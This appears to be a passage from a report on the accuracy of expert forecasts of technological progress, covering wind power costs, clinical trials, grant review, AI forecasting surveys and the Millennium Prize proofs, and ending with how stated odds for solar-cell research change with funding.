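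Wind power experts underestimated how quickly costs would fall. In 2015, 163 specialists estimated future costs, including a low figure that they saw only a 10% chance of beating. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) reports that within five years costs had fallen below even the low figures, both on land and at sea. Asking so many people hadn't helped, because most of them made the same mistake. *Expert Predictions about the Future of Onshore and Offshore Wind Energy* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) estimates that onshore costs fell by 35% to 46% with each doubling of capacity between 2014 and 2019, compared with 10% to 20% over the longer term.

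Berkeley Lab can only speculate about the causes. Larger turbines may be one, but a turbine designer might never think about others, such as competitive auctions, low interest rates and cheap materials.

The researchers repeated the survey in 2020 with 140 experts, who expected wind power in 2050 to cost about half what the 2015 panel had predicted. They started from a lower current cost but expected similar percentage declines from then on. Their forecasts imply that onshore costs will fall by about 13% with each doubling of cumulative capacity, in line with the long-term record. That rate will prove right if the burst of progress was temporary. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, the journal article on the two surveys, concludes that planners should allow for considerable uncertainty. The middle halves of the two panels' answers barely overlapped,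 so an agency would be wise to widen the ranges its own panel gives.

Projections for technologies other than wind, and projections made without expert elicitation, have the same problem. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) cites recent studies showing that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

### Whether a technology arrives, and when

A breakthrough either happens or doesn't, so forecasts of events are closer to the agency's problem than forecasts of costs. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, though the reason isn't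 clear from the data.

Savage and colleagues report that the success rates in that review of more than 300 forecasts were 38% at short range, 39% at medium range and 14% at long range. Success rates don't measure calibration, because a forecaster who had given each long-range event a 14% chance would have been exactly right about the odds. But the drop is a reason not to treat a confident long-range prediction as near certain. The finding about experts is more encouraging on the agency's main question, whether organic cells can ever reach the target, than on the 2035 deadline.

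### Clinical trials

Medicine has the best data on people forecasting their own research. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues emailed the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 replied. Each gave the probabilities that their trial would show a statistically significant benefit on its main measure, recruit as many patients as planned, and close on schedule.

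The last column of the table shows discrimination, measured by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Outcome | Trials with a known result | Average forecast | Actual frequency | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit on the main measure | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.77 |
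| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Closing on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The investigators' Brier score was no better than the 0.25 that somebody would get by saying 50% every time, yet they were fairly good at telling which trials would succeed. Their optimism cancelled out the benefit of what they knew. Benjamin and colleagues put the investigators' calibration error at 0.064 on the Brier scale, so forecasts with the same ranking and no calibration error would have scored about 0.19. A funder could get some of that improvement by learning from earlier trials how much to lower the investigators' odds. The AUC, which measures how well the investigators ranked the trials, is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.85.

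The investigators' forecasts of recruitment and timing were much less accurate than forecasting 50% every time would have been. This matters for any breakthrough with a deadline, because "15% by 2035" combines a forecast about chemistry with one about a schedule. The agency could ask the engineer separately for the odds that the cells will ever reach the target and the odds that they will do so in time.

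Investigators may know things about their own trials that outsiders don't. Doussau, Kane and colleagues, in *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, cite earlier research suggesting that experts can't predict which treatments will fulfil their promise. Some of the difference may reflect the mix of trials, because a varied group is easier to rank than a set of similar cancer drugs. Public descriptions of trials also contain some of the information useful for predicting success. Doane (2025), in *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D*, trained a language model on trial registrations and reached an AUC of 0.74 and a Brier score of 0.185. He used different trials and a different definition of success, so his figures don't show whether the model would beat the investigators.

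### Drug companies' own odds

Drug companies estimate how likely a candidate is to work and win approval. Doane says they commonly start from an industry-wide success rate, about 10% overall, and adjust it using the judgement of the project's own technical experts. He warns that project teams have a vested interest in the estimate.

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) uses a more structured approach. Since 2014 it has run more than 60 elicitations, using the Sheffield framework, to help design trials and decide which drugs to continue. Experts give probabilities for different sizes of a drug's true effect, and statisticians work out how often the planned trial would succeed for each size. Suppose the experts think that no effect, a modest effect and a strong effect are equally likely, and the trial would succeed 3%, 50% and 90% of the time in those cases. The trial's overall chance of success is the average,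 about 48%. The experts don't have to guess how likely the statistical test is to succeed, because computers calculate that better.

This approach should reduce arithmetic errors, but it can't correct experts who are too hopeful about the drug, a bias that only a long record of outcomes would reveal. Eli Lilly has built such a record. *Probability Assessments to Support Portfolio Management at Eli Lilly* (Persinger and Andersen, 2025) describes the company's approach and its evaluation of 26 years of probability assessments. Published descriptions of the GSK scheme focus on the method.

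### Repeating experiments

Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 cancer researchers and 58 trainees about the first six mouse studies that a large project was repeating to see whether the results held up. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a repeat study would again find a statistically significant effect and a 50% chance that the effect would be as large as before. Five of the six repeat studies had reported results when the paper came out, and none had succeeded by either standard.

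If each study had a 75% chance of success and the outcomes were independent, the chance of five failures would be about one in a thousand. But the outcomes were probably not independent, since one project organised all the replications. Critics thought the project's fixed plans were too rigid, and two of the replications were judged uninterpretable. The researchers may have overestimated the original findings or underestimated how hard it is to repeat somebody else's work.

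Benjamin and colleagues also found that experts were slightly less accurate about studies close to their own work. Their average Brier score for statistical significance was 0.61 on those studies and 0.52 on others, a gap that chance could explain. Experts whose own papers had more citations did better, and confident experts did worse. But because there were five failures and no successes, the most pessimistic person automatically got the best score. These results therefore reflect how optimistic the experts were and can't show whether they could tell sound experiments from weak ones.

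Larger studies do allow that test. The Stockholm School of Economics describes one in which people judged claims from early COVID-19 papers, and researchers then repeated 29 of the studies. Beginners classified 69% correctly and experienced participants 61%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. *Forecasting Social Science* covers 100 research projects, 66 of them with results. Like the trial investigators, forecasters misjudged the size of the effects, which they overestimated on average, but their average forecast for a project was a good guide to which effects would be larger.

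### Industrial research

By the 1960s, companies were asking managers for odds of technical success. *Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&D Projects* (Meadows and Marquis, 1968) covers 144 projects from five industrial laboratories, two of which had recorded odds before approving each project. At a chemical company's laboratory, these odds were little use for telling successes from failures. At an equipment maker's, projects with higher odds succeeded more often, but the link was too weak for accurate predictions.

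Forecasts of development cost were little better. The most accurate set accounted for only 25% of the variation in actual costs, even after Meadows and Marquis applied the best simple correction. Errors were larger for more ambitious work. In one chemical laboratory, projects customers requested cost 1.27 times the estimate on average, while the laboratory's own ideas cost 2.2 times. Meadows and Marquis suggest that customers mostly asked for modest changes to existing products. They also cite a study of 26 military programmes in which final costs averaged 1.4 times the estimate for small technical advances and 3.4 times for large ones. Errors in cost estimates for attempted breakthroughs are therefore likely to be closer to the larger figures.

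Odds may become more useful as a project goes on. Souder (1969), in *The validity of subjective probability of success forecasts*, studied research projects at the chemical company Monsanto, where people repeatedly estimated the odds of success. For some types of project, changes in the odds over time predicted success or failure, and gave better early warning than several standard progress measures. An agency that polls its experts every year might therefore see trouble before a project misses a milestone. But if the trend predicts the outcome better than the latest estimate alone, the experts are changing their minds too slowly, and the drift test checks for this kind of predictable movement.

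*Calling the shots in R&D* (Balthasar, 1978) is more positive about longer forecasts. Drawing on experience at the Swiss drug company Sandoz, it presents subjective odds as a reliable guide to potential success five to ten years ahead. This doesn't necessarily contradict the chemical laboratory's record, because a company's odds can match its overall success rate without helping it choose between projects, as with Anna's forecasts of 20% for every project.

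Outsiders with no stake in a project can be good at ranking projects by their chance of success. *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* examined a programme in which experts rated inventors' ideas on 37 features and then made an overall forecast. Across 559 ideas, the experts accurately ranked which were more likely to reach the market. *Key Success Factors for Technological Entrepreneurs' R&D Projects* reports that a formula using only four characteristics, including expected profitability and development risk, predicted the outcomes of early-stage projects with 80.9% accuracy, better than research managers or venture capitalists did. Accuracy figures can mislead when most projects fail, since always predicting failure is right 80% of the time if one project in five succeeds. But a simple checklist costs little, and an agency could compare its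 result with the panel's odds.

### Grants

Funding bodies usually ask reviewers for scores instead of probabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* (2023) proposes asking for explicit forecasts and checking them later. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) tested how well ordinary scores predict results, using 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark. The study followed the funded projects for at least five years. It measured reviewers' expertise by using a language model to compare the text of each proposal with the reviewer's own publications.

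Overall, scores were at best weakly related to later publications and citations. Franzoni and colleagues found a stronger relationship in the quarter of reviews where the reviewer's expertise most closely matched the proposal. They sorted scores into five bands, and funded projects that these specialists scored one band lower went on to receive 63% fewer citations and produce 20% fewer publications. Other reviewers' scores didn't predict outcomes to a statistically significant degree.

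The specialists also made larger errors on average. They were accurate when they disliked a proposal, but many of the proposals they praised did badly. An agency should therefore take a specialist's bad review more seriously than a good one. Franzoni and colleagues can't tell whether the specialists overrated their field's importance, looked for evidence that fitted their views or deliberately promoted their area.

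The Foundation funded only about one proposal in six, so most proposals had no outcome to check. To allow for this, the researchers modelled which proposals won funding and used that model to adjust the link between scores and outcomes. The method requires a factor that affects the funding decision but is unrelated to the quality of the research. They chose the reviewer's workload, which ranged from 1 to 189 applications in a month. If busy months also brought weaker proposals, the adjustment would be wrong. The Foundation also chose reviewers partly for their expertise, and specialists may have received the proposals that were easier to judge.

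A randomised trial can deal with this last problem. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (Franzoni, 2025) is a registered plan to randomly assign each reviewer a proposal either close to or further from the reviewer's own work. Reviewers would predict the project's publications, citations and other results, and the researchers would compare the two groups' errors. *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes* (Franzoni and Stanaj, 2026) lists mid-March 2026 as the end date. Franzoni and Stanaj have not yet published the results.

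The grant-maker Open Philanthropy does ask its staff for probabilities, and has checked them. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions about grants and scored 743 of them as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Unlike the trial investigators, the staff were mostly well calibrated but weak at discrimination. Prieto notes that they usually spent only seconds or minutes on a prediction.

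The main exception was events that staff had given a 90% or higher chance, which happened only slightly more than half the time. There were just eight of these predictions, but if each had a true chance of 90%, five or fewer would come true only about 4% of the time. Events given 10% or less had an average forecast of 6% and happened 12% of the time. That gap may be due to chance, but it matters because breakthroughs often get odds in this range, and few other records test forecasts this low.

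Most of these predictions were about things like hiring staff or renewing a grant, which are closer to milestones than to breakthroughs. Forecasters usually scored their own predictions, and may have chosen easy questions or judged unclear outcomes in their own favor.

### Pessimistic about technologies, optimistic about projects

The errors are opposite partly because the cost of a technology falls if any of many efforts succeeds, while a project succeeds only if one team solves every problem it faces.

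Experts who overlook other people's efforts are too pessimistic about the field. Suppose ten groups are trying to build a better seal for organic cells, each with an independent 10% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, but a chemist who knows of only four of the groups would say 34%, even if she judged those four perfectly. A project leader can also be too optimistic about the project by overlooking what can go wrong. In the earlier four-hurdle breakdown for organic cells, being ten percentage points too optimistic about every hurdle turned a true 8% into 17%.

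*Managerial Differences in Assessing Probabilities of Technical Success for R&D Projects* found that assessors' relationship to a project and their rank in the organisation both helped explain differences in the odds they gave. Working in an industry seems to affect forecasts less than having a project of one's own. In the 2020 wind survey, Wiser and colleagues found only modest differences between the cost forecasts of different types of organisation.

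Experts' optimism is better established than their pessimism, because it appears in medicine, social science and industrial research, in studies half a century apart. The evidence of pessimism comes mostly from forecasts about energy technologies in one period, when policy and markets changed quickly. In a decade of shrinking subsidies, the same forecasts might have looked too optimistic. Experts aren't always pessimistic about costs, as the industrial laboratories and military programmes that cost more than planned show.

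An engineer who hopes to lead the funded programme on organic cells may overrate her own team's chance of reaching the cost target by 2035 and underrate everyone else's. Both errors can affect her answer to the agency's question, which was whether anybody will reach the target by then. The agency can ask for the two probabilities separately and use outside evidence to adjust each one.

### The outcomes nobody recorded

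Some of the apparent pessimism may come from the choice of technologies. Suppose experts forecast a cost of 8 cents for each of two new kinds of solar cell. One reaches 4 cents and sells widely. The other stays at 12 cents, and nobody builds it. The forecasts were right on average, but a later study of market prices would include only the first cell, so the experts would appear too pessimistic by a factor of two. *Predictability of Costs, Time, and Success*, a study of military development projects, describes a similar problem. Military cargo aircraft had to stay roughly competitive with commercial ones, so the data contained no cargo projects with very large cost increases.

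Funding only the projects that reviewers rate highly can make their forecasts look too optimistic. Suppose 100 proposals each have a 20% chance of success. Reviewers can't tell them apart, and by luck they give half of them 10% and the other half 30%. The agency funds the half with higher odds, and 20% of those succeed. The reviewers' average forecast was right, but judged by the funded projects alone, they look ten percentage points too optimistic. This selection also makes discrimination harder to measure. If the chemical laboratory's managers correctly rejected hopeless ideas, the record of approved projects would not include those correct judgments.

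In the clinical-trial study, only 17% of the investigators replied, and researchers could score the main result only for trials that had finished and reported. Delays can also distort the base rates that researchers use for comparison. Benjamin and colleagues calculated that 27.3% of similar trials closed on time, but they based this figure on trials with a recorded completion date. In their own sample, where a trial still running after its deadline counted as late, the figure was 13.4%. Leaving out unfinished trials probably accounts for some of the difference.

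Selection is unlikely to explain all of the investigators' optimism, because the gap between 72% and 13% for closing on time is so large. It's a more serious problem for smaller gaps, such as 60% against 43% for the main result. To measure its effect, an agency would have to keep the odds for the proposals it rejects and check later whether anyone achieved the result with other money. Franzoni and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Li that came close to this by tracing published articles whose titles resembled those of funded and unfunded applications. In that study, review panels with permanent members who knew the applicants' work were generally better at identifying strong proposals, but no better at identifying weak ones.

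## How accurate have forecasts of AI breakthroughs been?

Forecasts about AI avoid some of these gaps, because the organisers of two large surveys wrote their questions in advance and can score the answers even if the event never happens. Both surveys covered breakthroughs. In 2022 forecasters gave odds that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and in 2025 they gave odds that AI would help solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI has since done both, sooner than most forecasters expected.

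### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and could earn rewards for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. The organisers' review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, covers the 38 of the 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

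Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could be chance. But individual forecasters failed to beat two rules that need no expertise: assuming that nothing changes and extending the current trend. That was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's answers was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

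On AI, both groups expected too little. The table shows the odds they gave to the results that AI systems went on to achieve.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level score at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
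| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' odds for the Olympiad were almost four times as high as the superforecasters', but both forecasts were poor. The experts' Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, where lower is better and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

The experts may have been more accurate than superforecasters about AI only because they were more optimistic. They were also more optimistic about climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. The most knowledgeable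 respondents in the German and Austrian technology surveys also tended to expect more progress than others did. For wind power, by contrast, experts had expected too little progress.

The organisers wanted to know whether near-term accuracy could show whose views on distant risks to trust, but so far it hasn't. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The questions ranged from bioweapons to hydrogen prices, so this doesn't rule out a link between accuracy about AI and views on AI risk. More of the questions will resolve in 2030.

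### The Millennium Prize forecasts

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems. The mathematician Alain Connes said at the time that the problems were "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture.

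In August and September 2025, 277 experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the regular survey that also covered slow, moderate and rapid progress, estimated the odds that AI would solve one of the other six, or substantially assist in solving it, by three dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports their answers.

| Deadline | A quarter of experts said at most | Median | A quarter said at least | A tenth said at least |
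|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| End of 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 65% |
| End of 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 95% |

The experts were computer scientists, economists, people in industry and staff at policy think tanks. Mathematicians were not a separate group, although at least one took part. The four groups gave similar odds, as did 58 superforecasters and about a thousand members of the public, with no sign that any group knew much more than the others about these problems.

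The first solution came about a year after the survey closed. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the prize problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can. According to the company's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its staff gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of AI agents, then passed the most useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17 hours. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

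On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, with the company's AI model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

### Which reasons held up

Panel members explained their odds in writing, so it's possible to check their reasons as well as their numbers.

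Many of those who gave high odds relied on a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, and might do so within a year or 18 months. Reporters later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Most people who gave low odds either didn't mention the statement or dismissed it as company talk. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about any of the problems.

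Hassabis was right about the problem and only about two months off on the date, though a rival company solved it first. This is one forecast from someone with an interest in sounding optimistic, so it doesn't show that laboratory leaders are reliable in general. But it was useful evidence, and some people wrongly ignored it.

Another disagreement was about whether success at contests would carry over to research. The optimists pointed to the Olympiad gold medals and to rising scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers. A mathematician on the panel replied that gifted students can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon using known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Others noted that AI had solved less than 10% of FrontierMath's hardest tier. Both points were true, but neither was a good reason to expect slow progress. A low score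 in 2025 showed that AI had far to go without showing how fast it was improving.

A more specific argument was that AI could get new results by applying known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find easy. The first half fits Navier–Stokes quite well. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's proof relied heavily on a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. Their version needed a badly behaved outside force acting on the fluid, but the prize problem allows only a smooth one. OpenAI's agents found a way to make the force smooth. The second half was wrong, because nobody had found that step easy.

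Some optimists were also wrong about the method. They thought Navier–Stokes would suit AI because computers could explore the equations numerically, but OpenAI's proof is analytical, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had likewise developed their method without computer simulations.

The Riemann proof is a harder test of the view that these problems need deep new ideas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March 2026 that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. In October an OpenAI model had proved a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians found many familiar ideas in that proof. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford thought at first glance that the November proof of the full hypothesis was "completely different".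 If he is right, the problem did need new ideas, as the sceptics expected, and their mistake was to assume that AI couldn't supply them.

Some sceptics also thought that success would require an entirely new kind of AI. The optimists expected better language models to be enough, with help from proof-checking software and human mathematicians, which is close to what happened with Riemann. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version he understood, and Claude then supplied key steps he had not yet mastered.

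Many sceptics cited the base rate of one solution in 25 years. That is one solution in about 150 problem-years, where a problem-year is one year that one problem stays open. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the six remaining problems would be solved was about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 45% by 2040. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance by the end of 2027 and a 20% chance by 2030, about the same as the base rate implies for a solution by anyone.

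The superforecaster Dan Mayland, who also works on the panel, rejects counting from the start of the prize. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he points out that the problems are about a century old on average. Counting from their origins would lower the chance for 2030 to less than 5%. Either way, the rate comes from a time when people worked on the problems without AI.

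### A breakthrough that may not count

The sceptics' remaining reason concerned the question's resolution criteria more than mathematics, and it may earn them the best scores. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) counts the answer as no unless, by the deadline, there are credible reports by the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI.

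The Clay Mathematics Institute is slow to recognise solutions. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) allows a prize only if the solution appeared in a suitable refereed publication at least two years earlier and mathematicians generally accept it. The institute may then appoint a committee to examine the solution in detail. Even if a journal had published OpenAI's proof on the day it came out, the two years would end in September 2028. The prize for the Poincaré conjecture came more than seven years after the proof was published. A similar delay would push a Navier–Stokes prize past the 2030 deadline as well.

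Mayland noticed the two-year rule and put his odds for 2027 at 2%, expecting this to help his Brier score. The table compares his forecast with two of the experts' answers.

| Odds for the end of 2027 | Brier score if the answer is no | Brier score if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (Mayland) | 0.0004 | 0.96 |
| 10% (median expert) | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 45% (a tenth of experts said at least this) | 0.20 | 0.30 |

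If the question resolves as no, the people who gave the breakthrough the highest odds will score worst, even though it arrived almost 16 months before the deadline.

A forecaster could give a low answer for 2027 without doubting AI. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance of a proof in time, but only a 5% chance that the Clay Institute would recognise it before the deadline. Her answer is 0.4 × 0.05, or 2%. Another forecaster who expects immediate recognition, but sees only a 2% chance of a proof, would give the same answer. Mayland was closer to the first forecaster, because he gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above the median expert.

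The criteria don't mention the prize or the two-year wait, so a plain public statement from the Clay Institute that AI had found a solution might be enough, and it could come before the end of 2027. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, has called the Riemann proof "an announcement of historic significance", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but this doesn't confirm a solution. The rules also forbid anyone affiliated with the Clay Institute from accepting requests to recognise a solution's status. In The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Bridson says that the prize rules date from before AI and that the institute hasn't decided about the prize. As of early December 2026, the panel's organisers had not announced a resolution. The European Mathematical Society, by contrast, took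 two days to call the Navier–Stokes result a milestone in the history of mathematics, in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026).

The word "assist" could also make the panel's question hard to judge. If people solve a problem with help from AI, five specialists must decide whether the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, which mathematicians are still examining. If it holds up, a judge could reasonably doubt that proving the hypothesis required Claude. Navier–Stokes is a clearer case because the agents produced the proof themselves.

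Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) sets different conditions for much the same event. The AI must work independently, and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the result. OpenAI's staff chose which versions of the problem to try and passed ideas between groups of agents, so it is debatable whether the AI worked independently. In August 2025 the median forecast was August 2035. By June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes proof, it had moved to December 2035. Only 17 or 18 people had answered, so the small shift means little, but there was no sign that they expected the result so soon.

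The official description of the prize problem lets a solver use a smooth outside force to make a flow break down, and OpenAI did that. Scientific American reports that many experts imagine the problem without any force, and that some may feel OpenAI used a loophole. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a breakdown without an outside force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, had already said he was thrilled that the problem was solved.

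Organisers can avoid much of this trouble by asking separate questions about a result and its recognition. For the mathematics, the first question could be whether a proof of the official statement will pass a Lean check by a given date. Similarly, if an agency funding organic solar cells relies on official cost statistics that appear two years late, it should ask separately whether the cells will reach the target by 2035 and whether the statistics will show it by then.

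### One surprise, or several

If the proof itself counts as the event, the median expert gave a 10% chance to something that happened. A single outcome is weak evidence of the panel's accuracy, and this one attracts attention because it happened. The same survey also covered AI's share of electricity use in 2027 and sales of AI-discovered drugs, and those forecasts could still turn out accurate or too high. The Riemann proof doesn't add a second test, since one solved problem is enough to make the answer yes.

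The four AI results from the 2022 tournament all depended on how quickly AI improved in general, so they are weaker evidence in the experts' favour than four independent results would be. If they were independent, the experts' probabilities for all four would multiply to about 1 in 500 and the superforecasters' to about 1 in 32,000, which would favour the experts by about 65 to one.

Suppose a forecaster in 2022 saw a 25% chance of fast AI progress. If progress was fast, each of the four results had an 80% chance, and otherwise each had a 5% chance. Her odds for any one result would be

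0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.05 ≈ 24%,

which is close to the experts' average. Her odds for all four would be

0.25 × 0.80⁴ + 0.75 × 0.05⁴ ≈ 10%,

about 30 times as high as if the results were independent. A second forecaster who saw only a 6% chance of fast progress would give each result just under 10%, like the superforecasters, and all four together about 2.5%. The results now favour the first forecaster by only about four to one. Yet they should convince both of them that progress is fast. A run of related surprises can therefore tell us a great deal about AI while telling us fairly little about who forecasts it well.

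The experts who answered the Millennium question had less excuse for being surprised, because they already knew about the Olympiad gold medals. The typical expert still gave AI only the odds that the old record implied. The organisers questioned the panel again in April and May 2026, before either proof. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that members had raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040. On a scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

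The experts' short-range forecasts may still have been too cautious. The evaluation group METR measures how long a software task, in human working time, AI systems can complete with 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the expected increase had occurred with more than seven months left in the forecast period.

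*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that surveys of AI researchers have consistently moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI. By the drift test, this is a warning sign that forecasters have been adjusting too slowly, but not proof, because the surveys differed in their questions and respondents.

Raising all of an AI panel's odds to correct for this would have helped with the mathematics, but optimism about technology can also be wrong, as it was in the same tournament's climate forecasts, which were far too hopeful. The AI surprises all involved test scores, contest problems, proofs or software tasks, where a computer or a marking scheme can often show whether an answer is right. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the ability to solve the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.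 If so, these results are a poor reason to raise the odds of a breakthrough that is hard to check.

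## How do the stated odds change with funding?

The engineer's 15% for organic solar cells assumes some level of research spending, even if nobody specified one. The agency sets that level, so it needs to know how a larger budget would change the odds. It can ask her for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume some condition holds, in this case a low, middle or high budget. If she answers 8%, 15% and 20%, she expects the first increase to add seven percentage points and the second to add five.

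Each expert has to estimate the odds at every budget because experts differ so much. If a sceptic judged the low budget and an optimist the high one, the gap between their answers would reflect their temperaments as well as the money. But an expert who sees three budgets can guess that the larger ones are supposed to raise the odds, and may adjust her answers for that reason alone.

Energy researchers have used this design more than most. In 2007 the US National Research Council urged the Department of Energy to use probabilities from experts when choosing which research to fund. Three groups ran large programmes of this kind: the University of Massachusetts (UMass) Amherst, Harvard, and the Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei (FEEM), an Italian research institute.

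### Odds of success at each budget

The UMass studies, which Erin Baker, Haewon Chon and Jeffrey Keisler began in 2006, come closest to the agency's question because they asked for the odds of defined technical successes. Baker and Solak explain in *Management of Energy Technology for Sustainability* that the experts helped choose which projects might produce a breakthrough, what targets would count as success and which budgets to consider. The budgets covered only US government money. The researchers then combined the experts' answers into one probability for each project and budget.

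*R&D Investment Strategy for Low-Carbon Energy Technologies* (McJeon and Clarke, 2012) reproduces the results for solar power. The investment column gives the present value of the whole programme, apparently in millions of 2005 dollars, the unit used in the paper's charts.

| Type of cell | Target: efficiency, lifetime, cost per square metre | Resulting cost per kilowatt-hour | Investment | Odds of success |
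|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | 15%, 30 years, $50 | 5.0 cents | 120 | 13% |
| Organic | 31%, 15 years, $50 | 3.0 cents | 860 | 4% |
| Inorganic | 15%, 30 years, $50 | 5.0 cents | 40 | 17% |
| Inorganic | 15%, 30 years, $50 | 5.0 cents | 80 | 43% |
| CIGS (a thin-film material) | 15%, 30 years, $50 | 5.0 cents | 80 | 2% |
| Third-generation | 37%, 30 years, $100 | 2.9 cents | 401 | 2% |

Only the inorganic cells have the same target at two budgets, and their stated odds of success rise from 17% to 43% when spending doubles. In the two organic rows, the odds are lower at seven times the budget, but the target also changes, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of funding.

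That is a surprisingly large jump. If the second $40 million only paid for another independent attempt with a 17% chance, the odds of at least one success would be 1 − 0.83², or 31%. The experts must have thought that a larger programme could do things a small one couldn't, such as build a pilot production line. However, only three experts took part in the UMass solar study, so one person's view could account for much of the jump.

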